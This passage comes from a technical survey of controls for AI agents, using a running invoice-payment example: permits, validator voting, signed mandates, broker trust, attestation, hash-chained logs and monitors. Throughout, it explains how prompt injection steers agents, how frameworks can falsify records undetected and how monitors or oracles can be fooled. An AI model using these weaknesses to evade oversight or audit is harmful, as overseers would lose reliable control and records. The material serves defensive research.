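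A sum of this kind can underrate an action that is dangerous in only one respect. A payment to a changed account number affects one supplier and exposes no data, so its score could be low even though the company may never recover the money. The design lets a company set a policy that requires stronger checks for a whole class of actions, and companies should do this for payments to changed account numbers.

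The validators are separate programs without credentials. Each receives the contract and the evidence, votes, and signs its vote together with the contract and a hash of the evidence, so nobody can reuse the vote for another action. The service verifies the signatures and counts the votes. In the prototype, two of three validators had to approve an action, and the security validator had a veto.

Voting helps only to the extent that the validators make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe proposals. Without a veto, and if their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least two of them accept the same unsafe proposal is

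```
3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007
```

or about 0.7 percent. If all three accept the same unsafe proposals, the rate remains 5 percent, and the veto makes no difference because the security validator is wrong too. The signatures don't help either, since each validator really did vote yes.

Models trained on similar data may well share errors. The three validators also read the same evidence, so a false warehouse record misleads all three, and a hidden instruction in an invoice reaches them all. He and Yu call for validators with different model architectures and prompts, but acknowledge that the validators may still share biases from training. They did not measure how often validators fail together.

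He and Yu tested the system on 500 proposals labelled by three engineers, in five runs on one workstation with simulated targets. The system wrongly admitted 0.4 percent. If that is a share of all 2,500 attempts, the ten errors could be the same two proposals admitted in every run. He and Yu do not name the models behind the validators or report how a single validator would have performed, so the benefit of voting is unknown. Decisions took a median of 185 milliseconds with validators and 1.84 milliseconds with rules alone.

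### Signed mandates for purchases

When a person decides, the signature should show what that person agreed to. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, argues that today's payment systems assume a human at the checkout and offer little verifiable evidence of what a user wanted. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to supply that evidence. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the release of version 0.2 to 28 April 2026. Google announced that it was handing the protocol over in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

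AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed mandate. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys. A linked Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Both mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, together with signed receipts. Older descriptions mention Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, but version 0.2 works differently, according to FARIGATE, an independent implementation.

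Each mandate can be open or closed. According to AP2, an open Checkout Mandate records the user's goals and limits before a shopping cart exists, while a closed one authorises a specific, final checkout. A user who is present can approve the final checkout directly. Otherwise, the agent completes the purchase within the open mandate's limits, for example by buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. According to Eco, a payments vendor, the user signs an open mandate that contains the agent's public key and a short expiry time, and the agent later signs the closed mandate with its own key and presents both. The recipients then check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one.

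Mandates resemble the delegation of tokens. The finance manager's standing permission for 500 euros corresponds to an open mandate, and the payment of 480 euros for invoice 2207 corresponds to a closed one. When the user is absent, the only human signature is on the limits, and no person has approved the particular purchase.

The link between a mandate and the merchant's offer is tighter. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping that can use AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full checkout response, including the merchant's signature. The buyer's side then signs all of it. If the merchant later raises the price, the new terms won't match the signed ones. If the buyer disputes the purchase, the merchant can show what the buyer's side accepted.

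A person approves what a screen shows, which may differ from the bytes being signed. If the agent writes the summary that the manager reads, a hidden instruction can make the agent display "480 euros to the paper merchant" above a request with a different account number. To prevent this, a program outside the agent's control has to build the display from the final request and have the manager's key sign the bytes of that same request. The broker then compares the signed request with the payment it is about to make. The display should include the account number, because an attacker can change it without changing the supplier's name or the amount.

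AP2 has had little use in practice. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), classed it as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026, before version 0.2 appeared.

### Whether people read what they approve

He and Yu list careless approval among the risks that remain in their design, but did not measure it. Research on older permission requests gives some indication of what to expect. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. Only 3 percent of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what permissions meant.

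Repetition reduces attention further. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues showed people security warnings repeatedly while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply at the second showing of a warning and kept falling after that.

Neither study involved agents, and a finance manager who is responsible for the money may read more carefully than someone installing a game. But the manager also has more to read. Approving 200 invoices a day at one minute each would take more than three hours. Under that pressure, the manager may check each payment less carefully than if only a few unusual ones needed a signature.

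He and Yu's routing system reduced the number of human approvals by 68.2 percent compared with sending every proposal to a person. The reduction depends on their mix of proposals and on the system choosing the right path. The system chose the same path as the engineers in 96.8 percent of cases, but this figure counts needless requests for approval and missing ones together as errors. A missing request is more serious because nobody reviews an action that needed a person, whereas a needless one only takes up a minute of someone's time.

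Another proposal is to show reviewers the structured contract, the evidence and the validators' votes instead of the agent's raw reasoning. A short form with the supplier, amount and account number is surely easier to check than a long transcript. But a reviewer who sees three favourable votes might trust a form that contains an error and sign it without looking at the invoice.

### Policies that are too loose or too tight

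A loose policy often goes unnoticed because the agent can still do its work. One of Rajagopalan and Rao's examples protects secrets by denying access to any file whose path contains "credential". The rule blocks `credentials.db` but would not block a file called `bank-key.txt`. A list of the folders the agent may read avoids this problem, but somebody has to extend it whenever the agent's work changes.

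Even specialists write policies with gaps. The first policy for the report task in *Agenra* allowed only public data to reach the recipient, but did not require that the data come from the report. In the recorded trials, agents had proposed five sends with content from elsewhere. The handwritten guard blocked all five, but this policy would have allowed them. An added rule on the origin of the message text now blocks them and still allows all six legitimate ways of completing the task. The rule checks only that the text came out of the program that removes confidential fields, so an attacker's text passed through that program is still allowed unless the policy also has a rule for the program's input.

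Tightness is easier to notice, but its cause can be surprising. In *Agenra*, a policy with quotas can block legitimate work after somebody *widens* a permission. Suppose the invoice agent has two permissions, in this order:

```
1. one payment to S-120
2. one payment to S-114
```

The agent can pay S-114 and then S-120. An administrator now extends permission 1 to cover "S-120 or S-114". The core uses the first permission that fits, so the payment to S-114 uses up permission 1. The remaining permission covers only S-114, so the core refuses the payment to S-120. The agent can also now pay S-114 twice, which the original permissions did not allow.

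To see what small mistakes do, the researchers used a program to alter policies systematically in 67 ways. Five changes allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked useful work, and two did both. Another 31 did not change the test results, and the system rejected seven as invalid. The changes thus blocked useful work far more often than they allowed something forbidden, although people's mistakes may differ from the program's changes.

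*Agenra* can check a proposed change before it takes effect. In a set of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, the check confirmed all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. The check took about a tenth of a second. But a change that preserves existing work can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending the report from one to two breaks nothing but permits a second send. To find such problems, a separate program tries every sequence of calls up to a given length. For six tools and six steps, this took less than a second. For eight steps, it took about two and a half minutes and 12 million states, so this method is impractical for longer tasks.

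The number of policies also matters. With a separate rule for each person and each resource, 4,000 employees and 100 tools would need 400,000 rules. Rajagopalan and Rao say that MAPL needs only about log *M* + *N* policies for *M* users and *N* resources, because teams inherit the rules of their departments. But the logarithm gives the number of levels in the organisation, not the number of units. A company of 4,096 people in groups of eight has four levels but 585 units. Any of these units may want its own rules, and inheritance saves work only for those that don't.

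*Agenra* did not study developers at work, so it remains unclear how hard such policies are to write. An early version of the policy for the report task took 37 lines of declarations, plus 79 lines of code to connect the tools.

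## Brokers between agents and trust in the broker

Agents also contact each other directly. The paper merchant's billing agent might ask the company's invoice agent about an unpaid bill, and somebody has to decide which agents may start such a conversation. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker, called the Provider, that makes this decision. The Provider keeps a register of users and agents and enforces each owner's rules on incoming contact. Unlike a delegation chain, which determines what an agent may do, SAGA determines who may talk to an agent and how often.

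### How two agents get in touch

1. **The user registers.** The finance manager opens an account with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that the manager is a real person.
2. **The user registers an agent.** The manager generates the invoice agent's keys, signs the public ones together with the agent's network address, and uploads them. They include a batch of one-time keys. The private keys stay with the agent.
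3. **The user sets a contact policy.** Each rule has a pattern for agent names and a budget of one-time keys, such as 10 keys for `*@papermerchant.example:billing`. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. An agent that matches no rule gets no key.
4. **The other agent asks for contact.** The billing agent requests the invoice agent's details. If the policy allows it, the Provider returns the address, the public keys and a single one-time key, and lowers the budget by one.
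5. **The agents compute a shared key.** The billing agent presents the one-time key to the invoice agent, along with the Provider's signature on its own registration. Each agent then combines its own private key with the other's public key.
6. **The invoice agent issues a token.** It encrypts the token with the shared key. The token contains a nonce, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the billing agent's public key.
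7. **The agents talk.** The billing agent attaches the token to every request, and the invoice agent checks the holder, the time and the count. The Provider takes no part until the token runs out.

The fifth step uses the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. If the private keys are *x* and *y*, the public keys are g^x and g^y, calculated modulo a large prime number:

```
invoice agent:  (g^y)^x = g^(xy)
billing agent:  (g^x)^y = g^(xy)
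```

Both compute the same value, which nobody can feasibly derive from the public keys alone. The token requires proof of possession, so a thief also needs the billing agent's keys, and even then the same limits apply. SAGA does not examine the agents' messages to each other. If the policy admits a malicious agent, the token limits how long and how often that agent can make requests, and the owner can block the agent from getting another token.

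### Fewer trips to the Provider, longer exposure

An agent must return to the Provider whenever a token runs out. For *m* requests and a limit of *Q* requests per token, Syros and colleagues calculate the added time as

```
(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms of cryptography) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up
```

With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, 100 requests incur 1.57 seconds of overhead if each token allows ten requests, and 0.157 seconds if one token covers them all. But an attacker who takes over the billing agent can use whatever remains of its token. Syros and colleagues describe this as a choice between speed and security, because larger limits reduce the traffic to the Provider but lengthen the period in which a compromised agent can do harm. The contact budget also limits the total number of requests, so ten one-time keys and ten requests per token allow at most 100 requests before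 the manager has to renew the budget.

In measurements with the two agents in Asia and Europe, the Provider on the US west coast and ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to a task. That was less than 0.6 percent of the fastest task, which took about 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The Provider also took about 0.2 seconds to register each user or agent, a one-time step.

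If the manager blocks the billing agent, the Provider gives it no more keys. Syros and colleagues write that removing an agent from the contact list also ends the use of existing tokens. But the check they specify for each request covers only the holder, the expiry time and the count, so the invoice agent would have to learn of the removal some other way.

The same limits determine what happens when the Provider is offline. Agents with valid tokens can keep using them, but nobody can make new contacts or renew a token. An outage at a payment broker is more disruptive because it stops every payment. The company might therefore want a backup route to the bank, but if the agent can reach that route, the broker no longer provides complete mediation.

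### What a dishonest Provider could cause

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the protocol, though it may try to learn who contacts whom. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) drops this assumption. "Byzantine" components may behave in any way, including giving false information. The paper considers an attacker who controls part of the Provider's decision-making software or part of its database, and identifies six classes of harm.

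| Class of harm | Example | After the Provider has been repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Users or agents cannot join | The manager cannot register the invoice agent | A corrupt record may still occupy the one account each person can have |
| Users join without an identity check | Nobody can trace an agent to a responsible person | All users may have to prove their identity again |
| Private data leaks | Attackers obtain email addresses and login details | The leak is permanent |
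| Owners lose control of their agents | The manager revokes an agent and gets a confirmation, but the agent stays active | Control returns, but earlier contacts remain |
| Forbidden contact succeeds | An agent outside the policy reaches the invoice agent | The policy works again, but the damage may remain |
| Permitted contact fails | The merchant's billing agent cannot get through | Contact resumes, but missed work may stay missed |

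They carried out 16 attacks, at least one in each class. Some of SAGA's cryptography still helps against a corrupt Provider. Owners sign their agents' one-time keys, so the Provider cannot simply invent new ones, though it can hand existing ones to the wrong agents. In the SAGA prototype, the Provider included the authority that certifies the owners' keys, so these signatures protect less than they would with an independent authority.

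### Replicas that can outvote a liar

A company can run several replicas of a broker so that the service survives a crash. Common protocols for this need 2*f* + 1 replicas to survive *f* crashes, because a majority must keep running. These protocols do not protect against a replica that sends false information.

For that, the system needs 3*f* + 1 replicas. Suppose *f* of *n* replicas may be dishonest. The system cannot wait for all *n* answers, since the dishonest replicas may never reply, so it has to decide after *n* − *f*. The missing answers may have come from honest replicas that were merely slow, in which case up to *f* of the answers received are false. The honest answers have to outnumber them:

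```
(n − f) − f > f,   so   n ≥ 3f + 1
```

Tolerating one dishonest replica therefore requires four machines instead of three, and tolerating three requires ten instead of seven. *Right to History* (2026) mentions an older design that gives each replica a small trusted memory, where it can add entries but not change existing ones. This design raises the share of dishonest replicas that a system can tolerate from a third to a half, with an overhead of about 4 percent.

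Laws and colleagues built a replicated version of SAGA and three alternatives with lower overhead. The table gives the throughput for requests to contact another agent and the time the Provider adds to one task.

| Design | When it deals with a wrong answer | Throughput compared with SAGA | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA, protected against crashes only | Never | 100% | 0.323 s |
| Replicas that outvote a liar | Before it takes effect | About 1% | 2.452 s |
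| Monitoring by the cloud operator | Afterwards | About 95% | At most 0.338 s |
| Auditing by users | Afterwards | About 85% | At most 0.338 s |
| Hybrid, with one of ten parts fully replicated | Depends on the part | Not stated | 0.632 s on average |

An extra two seconds matter little when the language model needs 8 to 34 seconds per task. The loss of throughput is a bigger problem for a Provider with many customers. The tests also understate the overhead, because they replicated only the database, and complete protection requires replicating the decision-making software in the same way. In the hybrid, the average is low because nine parts are fast, but agents in the other, fully replicated part still wait for the slow protocol.

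Replication prevents wrong decisions only while no more than *f* replicas are corrupt. If all four run the same faulty program, or one administrator controls them all, a single break-in can corrupt more than *f*. Replication also doesn't prevent leaks, as Laws and colleagues acknowledge, because every replica can read the data it stores. If each of a payment broker's four replicas held the bank key, a thief could steal it from any one of them and then make payments without a vote. To prevent this, the company would have to split the key or have the bank require several signatures.

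### Catching the Provider afterwards

Monitoring compares the messages between the Provider and its clients with the changes in the database. If a client revokes an agent and the matching change does not appear within 100 milliseconds, the monitor reports the missing change. In the tests, the monitor found every attack after a short delay. Monitoring depends on a complete record of the messages, an accurate copy of the database and an honest operator.

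Auditing needs no access to the Provider's machines. A user carries out test actions with known correct results, such as revoking an agent and then trying to contact it. If the auditor makes *m* checks every δ seconds, the Provider misbehaves on a share α of requests, and a check notices misbehaviour with probability *q*, the expected time until detection is

```
δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)
```

With four checks every 15 seconds and *q* = 1, a Provider that cheats on 30 percent of requests is caught after about 20 seconds, and one that cheats on 1 percent after more than six minutes. The formula assumes that the Provider treats the auditor like every other user, as it did in the tested attacks. A Provider that cheated only the company with the invoice agent would pass every audit by other users, so the company would have to run its own audits.

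Both methods need far fewer resources than replication because they detect a wrong answer only after letting it through. Late detection may be good enough for a contact that the owner can break off, but a payment of 4,800 euros can be irrecoverable by the time anybody reads the alarm.

### What hardware attestation proves

A company that uses somebody else's broker may want to know whether the broker runs the program its operator claims. Some processors and cloud services offer a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how such an environment can give a remote verifier cryptographic proof that it is running specific, unmodified code. This is hardware attestation, which differs from the attestations in MAPL, which are signed statements about completed steps.

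*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents that strangers reach over the internet. The developers of these agents may advertise a safety filter and then leave it out.

1. The environment loads the program with the filter and computes a hash of it, the *measurement*.
2. The developer's agent, which can stay secret, is loaded afterwards and runs under the program's control.
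3. For each answer, the environment signs a document with the measurement and a hash of the question and the answer.
4. The user checks the signature against the platform's public key, computes the measurement of the published program independently, and compares the hashes.

In tests with OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud, users could detect every change to the filter, the document or the answer. Running in the protected environment made responses and filtering 25 to 38 percent slower, and each document took another 98 milliseconds. The machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

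The filter recognised only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and the proof would have been equally valid for every one it missed. Likewise, if the payment broker compares amounts incorrectly, attestation confirms only that the faulty program is running. A measurement taken when the program starts also leaves out anything the program loads later. For the invoice agent's broker, that could include the approved list, unless the program adds a hash of the list to the signed document. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn that a flaw could let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the environment and bypass the filter.

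Attestation also moves trust to the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud, because that company protects the signing key. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's behaviour as well as its program's identity. It would check the agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorised job, though somebody still has to choose the right limits.

### A log with four entries

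A broker's log serves a different purpose, which is to let someone establish later what happened. CapSeal's audit trail, like most others, links its entries by hashes. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' calls against signed mandates, computes each link from the previous link and the new entry:

```
link(i) = H( link(i−1), entry(i) )
```

In this example, the broker computes each log entry's link by multiplying the previous link by 31, adding the amount and taking the remainder after division by 997. The first entry uses 1 as the previous link. Real logs use a strong hash function over the whole entry. After the broker has written four entries, somebody changes the second amount from 420 to 120 euros to hide a payment of 300 euros.

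| Entry | Original link | Link after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid S-114 480 euros | 511 | 511 |
| 2. Paid S-120 420 euros, later changed to 120 | 309 | 9 |
| 3. Refused 4,800 euros to an unlisted account | 421 | 94 |
| 4. Paid S-131 75 euros | 165 | 995 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the stored link of 309 no longer matches, and a verifier finds the error at the second entry. If the forger also recalculates the later links, the log is consistent and ends in 995. A verifier can then detect the forgery only if it knows from another source that the last link was 165. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a broker that runs on a separate machine from the agent, therefore gives operators the latest link to store where nobody can overwrite it.

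Including a secret key in each link helps expose tampering, as long as the forger doesn't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a log with such a key exposed all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries. The broker has the key, though, so it can still tamper with the log undetected.

Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier than rewriting entries. Without the fourth entry, the log ends in 421 and is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect the removal, a verifier needs both the number of entries and the last link from an independent source.

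In a long log, checking one entry by recomputing the whole chain is slow. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs instead:

```
a = H( H(entry 1), H(entry 2) )
b = H( H(entry 3), H(entry 4) )
root = H( a, b )
```

To prove that the second entry belongs to the log, the broker supplies the hash of the first entry and *b*. The verifier computes the root from these and the second entry, then compares it with a copy obtained earlier. *Right to History* gives the size of such a proof as 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It also uses a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. This protection works only if outsiders keep copies of the roots and compare them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026)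 presents a log for policy decisions with signed roots but does not implement this outside checking.

### The missing entry and the false one

None of these methods reveals a payment that the broker never recorded. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for entries that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

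Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the limitation in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose the company claims that every payment had a permit. In one possible history, the log lists every payment, and each had a permit. In another, the broker also made a payment without a permit and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, including its signatures and links, even if an outsider has stored the last link. A rule that uses only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

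A false entry escapes detection for the same reason. Suppose the broker in the example paid the 4,800 euros and then wrote that it had refused. Its signature proves that the broker wrote the entry, and the links prove that nobody has changed it since.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with agent frameworks, which usually write the only record of what an agent did. They added a hash chain to one framework and made the framework falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the chain's verification. Language models did not reliably detect falsified records either. When Dai and colleagues altered records after they were written, one model flagged 85 percent of the altered copies but also 42 percent of the clean ones. Another flagged only 5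 percent of the clean copies but missed about half of the altered ones, flagging 49 percent.

Gaps in the records also occur without any attack. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used framework for programming tasks, left some of the model's tool calls out of the records it saved. It rejected replies that contained several calls at once or an invalid argument, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

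### A record that the broker does not write

Dai and colleagues found these gaps with a second record, written by a separate process that the framework could not alter. This process logged all traffic with the model, the programs started and the files changed on the machine. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsifications. In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

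The second record can also fail to expose a false log entry. In one experiment, the framework logged that a failed test had passed and sent the model the same false report, so the recorded traffic matched the log. Only the separate record of the test program's exit code showed that the test had failed. An operator who controls both records can also falsify both. As evidence against such tampering, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which matched the second record byte for byte.

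For the invoice agent's broker, the bank statement is such a record. It shows whether the 4,800-euro payment that the broker recorded as refused went through, and it shows any payment missing from the log. It doesn't show who started a payment if the broker and the finance staff use the same bank login. In a case with the same problem, constructed by Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway recorded four emails and the agent's log recorded three, but a person might have sent the fourth from the shared account. Giving the broker its own bank login removes the doubt about who started a payment.

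Where no such statement exists, the service that receives a request can sign a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) collects these receipts in a Merkle tree for the agent's owner. The agent cannot forge them, but the tree's operator can withhold some, and a service can issue a false one if it colludes with the agent's operator. An agent that uses only services outside the scheme produces no receipts, so the owner cannot distinguish it from an agent that did nothing.

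A second party can also check an action before it takes effect. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the email gateway check for a valid approval before it delivers a message. Similarly, the bank could require the finance manager's signed permit with each payment order and verify the permit itself. A corrupt broker could then still withhold payments or omit them from its log, but it could not pay 4,800 euros to a stranger without a permit for exactly that payment.

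## What can be proved about a single agent

A bank that verifies permits itself limits what a corrupt broker can do. If the broker is honest, permits can limit the agent in a similar way. The *per-agent guarantee* is that if an agent causes a protected effect, a valid and unused permit for that effect existed and its conditions held. In symbols, with *V* for the eight conditions of He and Yu taken together:

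```
agent A causes protected effect e at time t
   ⇒  there is a permit Ω with
      V(Ω, request for e, target's state at t, platform, ledger)
```

An effect is protected if the target system lets only the broker cause it. For the invoice agent, payments from the company's account are protected, but reading the mailbox is not. The formula does not depend on how the model chose its request, so the guarantee is the same for a careful agent, a confused one and one that follows a hidden instruction.

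A valid permit does not guarantee a payment, because the broker may be down or the bank may refuse. The permit also doesn't have to be agent A's own, since He and Yu's permit has no field naming the agent that may use it.

### Theorem 1, case by case

He and Yu state the guarantee for changes to production systems as Theorem 1 and sketch a proof by contradiction. For the invoice agent, the proof starts from the assumption that the agent has paid a stranger 4,800 euros without a permit covering the payment. Five cases then lead to a contradiction.

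1. The agent went straight to the bank. It has no credential for the account, and the bank rejects every identity except the broker's, so no payment took place.
2. The agent went to the broker without a valid permit, or with one it had already used. The signature check or the nonce check failed, and the broker created no credential.
3. The permit had expired, or the company had revoked it. The broker compared the time and the revocation counter and refused.
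4. The permit was for a different payment, or the supplier's record had changed since the approval. The match or the comparison with the current state failed.
5. Nothing could enforce one of the permit's limits, such as the amount. The broker then refused before creating a credential. If the limit was enforceable, the bank or the broker's proxy applied it, and the credential could not pay more than the permit allowed.

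The cases in which the agent goes through the broker follow almost directly from the rule that one false condition leads to refusal. The policy version isn't in any of these cases, but the same argument covers it. All this is true of the design, but to rely on the running program, the company also has to trust about 4,200 lines of Go, a PostgreSQL database and the cloud provider's access control. Whether the direct route to the bank is closed depends entirely on how the company and the bank set up the account, not on the broker's code.

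The theorem is also slightly stronger than what the prototype can guarantee. It requires that the permit has not been revoked and the target has not changed, but the prototype can guarantee this only as of the broker's latest information, which may be slightly out of date. The theorem excludes emergency accounts, so it doesn't cover a change that an agent persuades an administrator to make through one.

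### What fails without each assumption

The theorem assumes that the agent has no standing credentials. If the agent finds a forgotten copy of the bank key, it can pay 4,800 euros directly. The broker never receives a request, so its eight conditions don't apply.

Taking credentials away from the agent is not enough if the bank also accepts payments from other programs. An accounting program with its own login might pay any order it finds in a shared folder. The agent could put an order there and cause a payment without a credential or a permit, using the accounting program as a confused deputy. Theorem 1 excludes this by assuming that the target, here the bank, accepts changes only from the broker and the temporary identities the broker creates.

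The consequences of a stolen key depend on which key it is. A thief with the approval service's signing key can sign a permit for 4,800 euros to any account. If the thief also fills in the current policy version, revocation counter and account details, all eight conditions hold. A thief with the key that the broker uses to sign its records can forge the history of past payments but cannot make a new payment.

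The ledger must also keep its entries when the database fails. If a copy that lags a few seconds behind takes over, it will lack any nonce that the broker reserved in those seconds. A permit whose nonce was lost can then pass the replay check again until it expires, and only the bank's handling of the idempotency token can prevent a second payment.

Finally, the limits in the permit must be enforceable. Suppose the broker's configuration wrongly states that the bank's temporary credentials can be limited by amount. The broker then creates a credential for a 480-euro payment that also works for 4,800 euros. Any program that obtains the credential before it expires can make the larger payment.

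He and Yu expressly do not claim that an approved action is safe, even if every assumption holds. They leave that judgment to the approval service. If the service approves a malicious proposal, the broker will carry it out. An attacker who changes the merchant's account number before the approval can therefore get a payment that complies with Theorem 1.

### Breaking cryptography or writing a prompt

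Rajagopalan and Rao make a bolder claim for Authenticated Workflows: "Breaking the system requires breaking cryptography, not crafting clever prompts." Their proofs assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, that the services storing keys, policies and logs work correctly, and that the checking code at each boundary works correctly and attackers cannot bypass it.

The claim follows from these assumptions for some attacks but not for others.

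| Attack | What stops it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Send a request in another agent's name | That agent's signature is missing | Cryptography |
| Repeat an old request | The signature covers a sequence number | Cryptography |
| Replace the policy named in a request with a looser one | The signature covers the policy's identifier | Cryptography |
| Rewrite the session's history | The hash chain no longer fits | Cryptography |
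| Steer the agent into requesting 4,800 euros | A payment limit | Policy |
| Steer the agent into reading a password file | A rule that covers this file | Policy |
| Steer the agent into paying 480 euros for paper that never arrived | A rule that requires confirmation of delivery | Policy |

An attacker who steers the agent doesn't need to forge anything, because the agent signs the request with its own key. In Rajagopalan and Rao's example, a poisoned document leads the model to request `credentials.db`. The signature is valid, and only the rule on file names blocks the request. Rajagopalan and Rao classify ten of the eleven attack patterns they tested, including prompt injection, as stopped by policy. The exception is session fixation, in which an attacker gets the victim to use a session the attacker chose in advance.

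They also state that they provide the mechanism and users supply the policy. An attacker therefore has to defeat one of the three assumptions to do something the policy forbids, but needs only a clever prompt to do something harmful that the policy allows.

Attackers can also use stolen keys and malicious code. Rajagopalan and Rao assume an attacker can take over a component and obtain its private key. The attacker can then sign valid requests without breaking any cryptography, and only the policy limits what the component may do. Key theft also undermines their lemma that signed logs prove who acted, since a signature shows only that someone had the key.

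By default, the checking code runs inside the application's own process, where a malicious plugin could attack it. Rajagopalan and Rao assume such attacks don't happen, though they point out that a checker at the remote end would still apply its own rules.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

The guarantees so far concern things that never happen. A result by Fred Schneider, published in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), explains why a simple monitor cannot guarantee more. If a monitor can only watch an execution and stop it, it can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule whose every violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it:

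```
execution σ violates the rule
   ⇒  some finite beginning of σ has no continuation that satisfies the rule
```

A monitor that stops a forbidden execution does so after a finite number of steps, based only on those steps. It would therefore also stop every other execution that begins with the same steps. If the rule allows one of these, the monitor has blocked legitimate work. A monitor can stop every forbidden execution without blocking legitimate work only if each forbidden execution has a beginning that no allowed execution shares.

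"No payment above 500 euros" and "no invoice paid twice" are both safety properties, although the monitor has to keep a record of paid invoices to enforce the second. The per-agent guarantee is also a safety property, because a payment without a permit violates it at a definite moment.

"Every approved invoice gets paid eventually" is a *liveness property*. An invoice could still be paid no matter how long it has been waiting, so the monitor never detects a definite violation. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid. By refusing requests, a broker can prevent forbidden payments, but it cannot make the agent finish its work.

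### Holding an effect back

Whether some effects look harmful depends on what follows them. *Kairos* gives the example of a coding agent that sets up a software project by following a guide from the internet. One step is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Legitimate guides include this step too, so a monitor that blocks the hook breaks ordinary setups, but a monitor that allows it may leave an attacker's script in the project.

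The *Kairos* monitor therefore has a third possible verdict:

```
verdict(events so far, new effect) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}
```

When it defers the hook, it writes the file to a copy of the project that only the agent can see. The agent carries on and saves its work, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and the policy blocks it. An *oracle*, which is a language model by default but can be a person, reviews this evidence and discards the hook.

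A monitor that can hold an effect and release it later can enforce more rules than Schneider's stop-only monitor. Suppose the company wants a payment to leave only if the agent also enters it in the accounts, and the agent sends the payment first. A stop-only monitor must allow or stop the payment before the agent makes the entry. If it allows the payment, the agent may never make the entry, but if it stops every payment, no supplier gets paid. A monitor that can hold the payment keeps it until the agent makes the entry, then releases both.

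The benefit depends on the kind of effect. The monitor can apply file changes to a copy. If a request returns only a confirmation, the monitor can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the real answer, such as the content of a web page, the monitor must decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

*Kairos* guarantees confinement, meaning that every effect leaving the agent's environment passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile and the oracle makes bad decisions. They do not cover escapes from the virtual machine or covert channels (hidden ways of passing information).

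*Kairos* explicitly does not guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. That depends on the operator's policy and on tracing where values came from, which fails if the agent deliberately disguises them. It also depends on the oracle, which reads the attacker's text and can be manipulated by it. The oracle rules only on deferred effects, so it cannot release anything the policy refuses.

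In the tests, holding doubtful effects instead of refusing them let the system complete more tasks. On AgentDojo, a strict version that refused every doubtful effect allowed about as many attacks as the full system but completed only 42.7 percent of the attack-free tasks, about half as many.

### Proving that an action keeps the agreed limits

A permit shows that someone approved an action, but not what the action will do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) replaces the approval with a proof about the action's effects. The parties write down constraints that must always hold, and the agent must supply a formal proof with each tool call that the call keeps them. A trusted program called the Airlock generates the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard,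 while the Airlock only has to check it, which is easy.

The statement depends on a model *D* of each tool. *D*(*s*, *s′*) means that a call starting in state *s* may pass through state *s′*. With *C* for the constraints, the agent must prove:

```
for every state s that fits what the agent has seen and satisfies C:
   at least one s′ has D(s, s′),  and
   every s′ with D(s, s′) satisfies C
```

Without the requirement of at least one *s′*, a call the model does not cover would pass, because a claim about every member of an empty set is always true.

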